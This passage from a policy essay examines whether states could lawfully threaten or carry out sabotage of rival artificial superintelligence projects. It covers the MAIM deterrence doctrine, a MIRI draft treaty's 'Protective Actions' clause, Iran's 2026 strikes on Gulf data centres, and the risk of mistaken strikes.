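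The RAND phrase does not settle the matter, because a state that lawfully defends itself also coerces its attacker and often acts alone. But Hendrycks and Khoja substitute a rival's ambition for the armed attack that the Charter requires. They write that states would disrupt ASI projects "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". Kellogg likewise let each state judge its own need for self-defence, but the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals held that such a judgment is not final.

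Their prediction about norms is more believable. States have already extended self-defence far beyond the text of Article 51, as Hurd showed, and a frightening new technology could extend it further. But nuclear history is a poor guide to how far, because governments came to accept that a nuclear power may threaten retaliation but have been much slower to accept attacks on a rival's unfinished weapons programme, such as the raid on Osirak. As Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, governments still regard training AI models as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable.

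A new norm would also apply to the states that promoted it. If the norm made racing towards ASI an act of war, China could cite it against American laboratories, which are generally thought to be ahead. Countries outside the race would also have a say, since a customary rule needs general acceptance, and many of them are building their own data centres.

### Writing the threat into a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition of consenting states, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns that ASI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing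 operations, a limit that several existing models already exceed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also restrict some research and put large groups of AI chips under inspection.

Article XII lets parties take "Protective Actions", up to and including military attacks, against anyone who breaks these rules in order to develop or deploy ASI. A party needs credible evidence that the activity is under way or that someone imminently intends it. The article contains several safeguards against misuse:

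- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The party may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or pursuing broader military aims. It must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- It must publish a statement of what it is targeting and what would make it stop, at the outset or as soon as security allows.
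- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased.
- The treaty's Executive Council reviews every action. If it finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, make the offender give up AI hardware or recommend Protective Actions against it.

In return, the other parties promise not to treat an action that meets the conditions as aggression or to retaliate for it.

Similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues made theirs explicit because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think it works better when the incentives are clear. Writing the threat down also let them set limits on it.

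This is a much better legal case than MAIM offers. Parties would have agreed to the limits, so a government that crossed one would be breaking the agreement, and others could take countermeasures without claiming self-defence. In the required statement, the attacking state would also have to name the conditions on which it will stop, which an Article 51 letter doesn't have to include. A target could meet those conditions without surrendering its government or territory, and the coalition could certify that it had met them.

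The case is weaker against states that never joined. A treaty cannot take away the rights of outsiders, so against them Article XII relies on Article 51 and the idea that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions". This argument would face the same objection as MAIM, that nobody has attacked. A party that gives a year's notice, hands over or disables its AI hardware, and then withdraws also remains subject to attack, although its consent has arguably ended. The drafters' notes list precedents, including the Stuxnet worm, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that powerful states have acted this way, but not that other states accepted a right to do so.

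Review is another weak point. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and it decides on short-notice inspections and amendments by consensus. If it judged attacks the same way, either country could block a finding against itself. The council also reviews an action only after it has begun. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The hope is that parties will wait for a ruling before they attack, but the draft does not require them to.

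Turkey invoked a similar clause when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers. A 1960 treaty had given Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to take "action" on the island with the sole aim of restoring its constitutional order. Lawyers still argue over whether "action" included force, and Turkish troops have never left. Article XII is clearer on both points because it mentions military action and bans permanent occupation. But the Cyprus treaty also permitted action for only one aim, and this did not limit what Turkey did.

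### The data centres that Iran bombed

Data centres were attacked in 2026 for reasons unrelated to ASI. At the start of March, in the first days of the war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, perhaps by a drone that landed nearby. Banks, payment platforms and other services in the Gulf had outages.

Iran said the buildings were military targets. It argued that the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). State television gave the odder reason that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work.

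Iran was appealing to jus in bello, the law on how to fight, under which a data centre is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that an attacker must establish this beforehand, so it may not bomb a building to find out what is inside. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian. The American military uses Amazon's cloud services, but it generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. There is no public evidence that any armed force was using these three centres. Moffet and Travers conclude in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that the strikes were probably war crimes.

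Even a sound version of Iran's argument would not help a government that wanted to strike in peacetime, because jus in bello gives nobody a right to start a war. A surprise attack on a rival's data centre would begin an armed conflict, so the attacker would have to justify it under the UN Charter and also obey the targeting rules. Those rules might well protect an AI laboratory. Just Security notes that a data centre does not become a target because it once trained a military model, since the armed forces must be using the centre or be going to use it. A company training a general model for commercial customers might not meet that test, however worried rival governments were.

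The strikes may still have changed what governments regard as normal. On 5 March American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran in response. Iranian news agencies then listed dozens of facilities in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure", including some owned by big American technology companies. A government that has bombed data centres in wartime can still rightly argue that peacetime strikes are different, but it will find it harder to call them unthinkable.

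### Would the threat slow anyone down?

A doctrine can deter only if rivals believe the attacks would work. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty, argues that sabotage would delay a project rather than end it. He has taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going, though he calls this a limited sample. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself. They argue that a racing state would have to spend money protecting its project, and that if it continued despite repeated warnings, others would have better evidence of its intentions.

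The attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put numbers on the whole chain of events. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives three estimates:

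1. There is a 70% chance that China will expect an American lead in ASI to leave it almost powerless.
2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will act, and do enough to delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. The figures are personal judgments, and raising or lowering each by ten points would change the result to 39% or 15%. Delaney also lists existing norms against striking civilian AI projects as a reason China might hold back. A legal doctrine for sabotage would be meant to weaken those norms, so it could raise the second estimate.

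### An illustration with invented numbers

A doctrine that sets a limit on a rival's AI project can make the rival more cautious and the state that wrote it less cautious.

Without a doctrine, the rival crosses the line 40% of the time. The state strikes after 30% of those crossings, and strikes by mistake in 2% of the cases where the rival has not crossed. With a doctrine, the rival takes the threat more seriously and crosses only 20% of the time. But the state now has plans, a legal argument and a reputation to protect, so it strikes after 50% of crossings. These also lead it to act on weaker evidence, so it strikes by mistake in 5% of the cases without a crossing. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such cases, and includes a third version in which the state has a doctrine but mistaken strikes stay at 2%.

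| | No doctrine | Doctrine | Doctrine, mistakes kept at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival crosses the line | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Strikes after a crossing | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistaken strikes | 12 | 40 | 16 |
| All strikes | 132 (13.2%) | 140 (14%) | 116 (11.6%) |
| Crossings with no strike | 280 | 100 | 100 |

With these numbers, the doctrine halves crossings but increases the total number of strikes. Mistaken strikes more than triple, partly because the state is more willing to strike and partly because there are more innocent cases to misjudge. The doctrine reduces total strikes only if the error rate stays below 4%. If the rate stayed at 5%, crossings would have to fall to about 18% before the doctrine prevented more strikes than it caused.

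Someone who fears ASI more than war will care most about the last row. The doctrine leaves 100 crossings unanswered instead of 280, and they might accept eight extra strikes to achieve that. Someone who thinks any strike between nuclear powers could end in catastrophe will disagree. Both should want fewer mistakes, since keeping them at 2% removes 24 strikes without leaving more crossings unanswered.

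Nobody knows the real rates, and a doctrine could change them in other ways. A rival might hide its project better, leaving less evidence and making mistakes more likely. The state would also lose some deniability, because once it had announced that it sabotages AI projects, it would be the first suspect whenever a rival's data centre caught fire, even by accident.

### Which terms would reduce mistakes?

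Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about triggers. American generals have suggested that they would answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force without specifying how severe, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Courts also routinely apply vague words such as "reasonable". But the victim of a cyberattack on a power grid can observe the attack, and a court hears both sides before it decides what was reasonable. Under MAIM, a vague trigger would let the state that wants to strike decide whether a triggering event has occurred at all.

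Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line drawn at "AGI", or human-level AI, would mean too little to guide anyone, and they offer intelligence recursion as a better one. MIRI objects that AI already speeds up AI research and will increasingly do so, with no obvious point at which assistance becomes recursion. A rival could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Abecassis also fears that a recursion could happen too fast for any response, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. He would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

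An earlier line is easier to check but harder to justify under the law on self-defence, because crossing it looks less like an armed attack. Owning a large data centre is about as far from an armed attack as owning a steelworks. A hostile military's recursion run would be a more plausible imminent threat, but spies might struggle to tell it from ordinary research. A state with a unilateral doctrine therefore has to choose between a trigger that others can verify and one that it can defend legally. States that sign a treaty avoid this choice, because they can agree that crossing an early line is a wrong in itself.

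Independent evidence would do the most to reduce mistaken strikes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM underrates how hard it is to see a rival's progress, and Iraq showed the danger of relying on secret intelligence that nobody else can test. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, and expect threats of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what happens inside a project until it can see inside. The draft treaty sets up inspections before anyone has to decide on an attack. A suspected party must open a site within 24 hours of a call from the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. But the council needs consensus to make that call, so China or the United States could apparently block inspections of its own sites.

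Reciprocal rules restrain the governments that write them more than one-sided rules do, because a government whose own laboratories could be sabotaged on the same grounds has a reason to define those grounds narrowly and insist on good evidence. Reciprocity could also make the threat of sabotage more effective. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, but thinks a settlement would be more likely if China offered to slow down too.

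States could instead adopt the opposite doctrine. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and back the promise with transparency and projects that can survive an attack. He fears that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also expects ASI to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage attacks, and neither plan needs a new exception to the ban on force.

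A promise not to attack depends on trust, which Mazarr admits is scarce. Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that protection is expensive and that an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a hidden, heavily defended project would alarm rivals more than a visible one. They are probably right if ASI arrives suddenly. If it arrives as slowly as Mazarr expects, a state that can survive an attack has time to watch its rivals and does not need to attack first.

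### Where governments stand

Private researchers produced MAIM, the draft treaty and the RAND proposals, and none of these commits a government. Mazarr observed that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed so far to think in terms of preventive strikes. American officials assumed that they could stay ahead, while Chinese experts, according to most reports, expected a more gradual contest. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Axios. After their presidents met in November, Trump said that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, which left the talks without a public position on sabotage.

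The US State Department has already published an argument that would suit such a doctrine. Its last-chance argument about Iran did not mention AI, but a Chinese lawyer would need to change only the weapon it names to use it to justify an attack on an American data centre.
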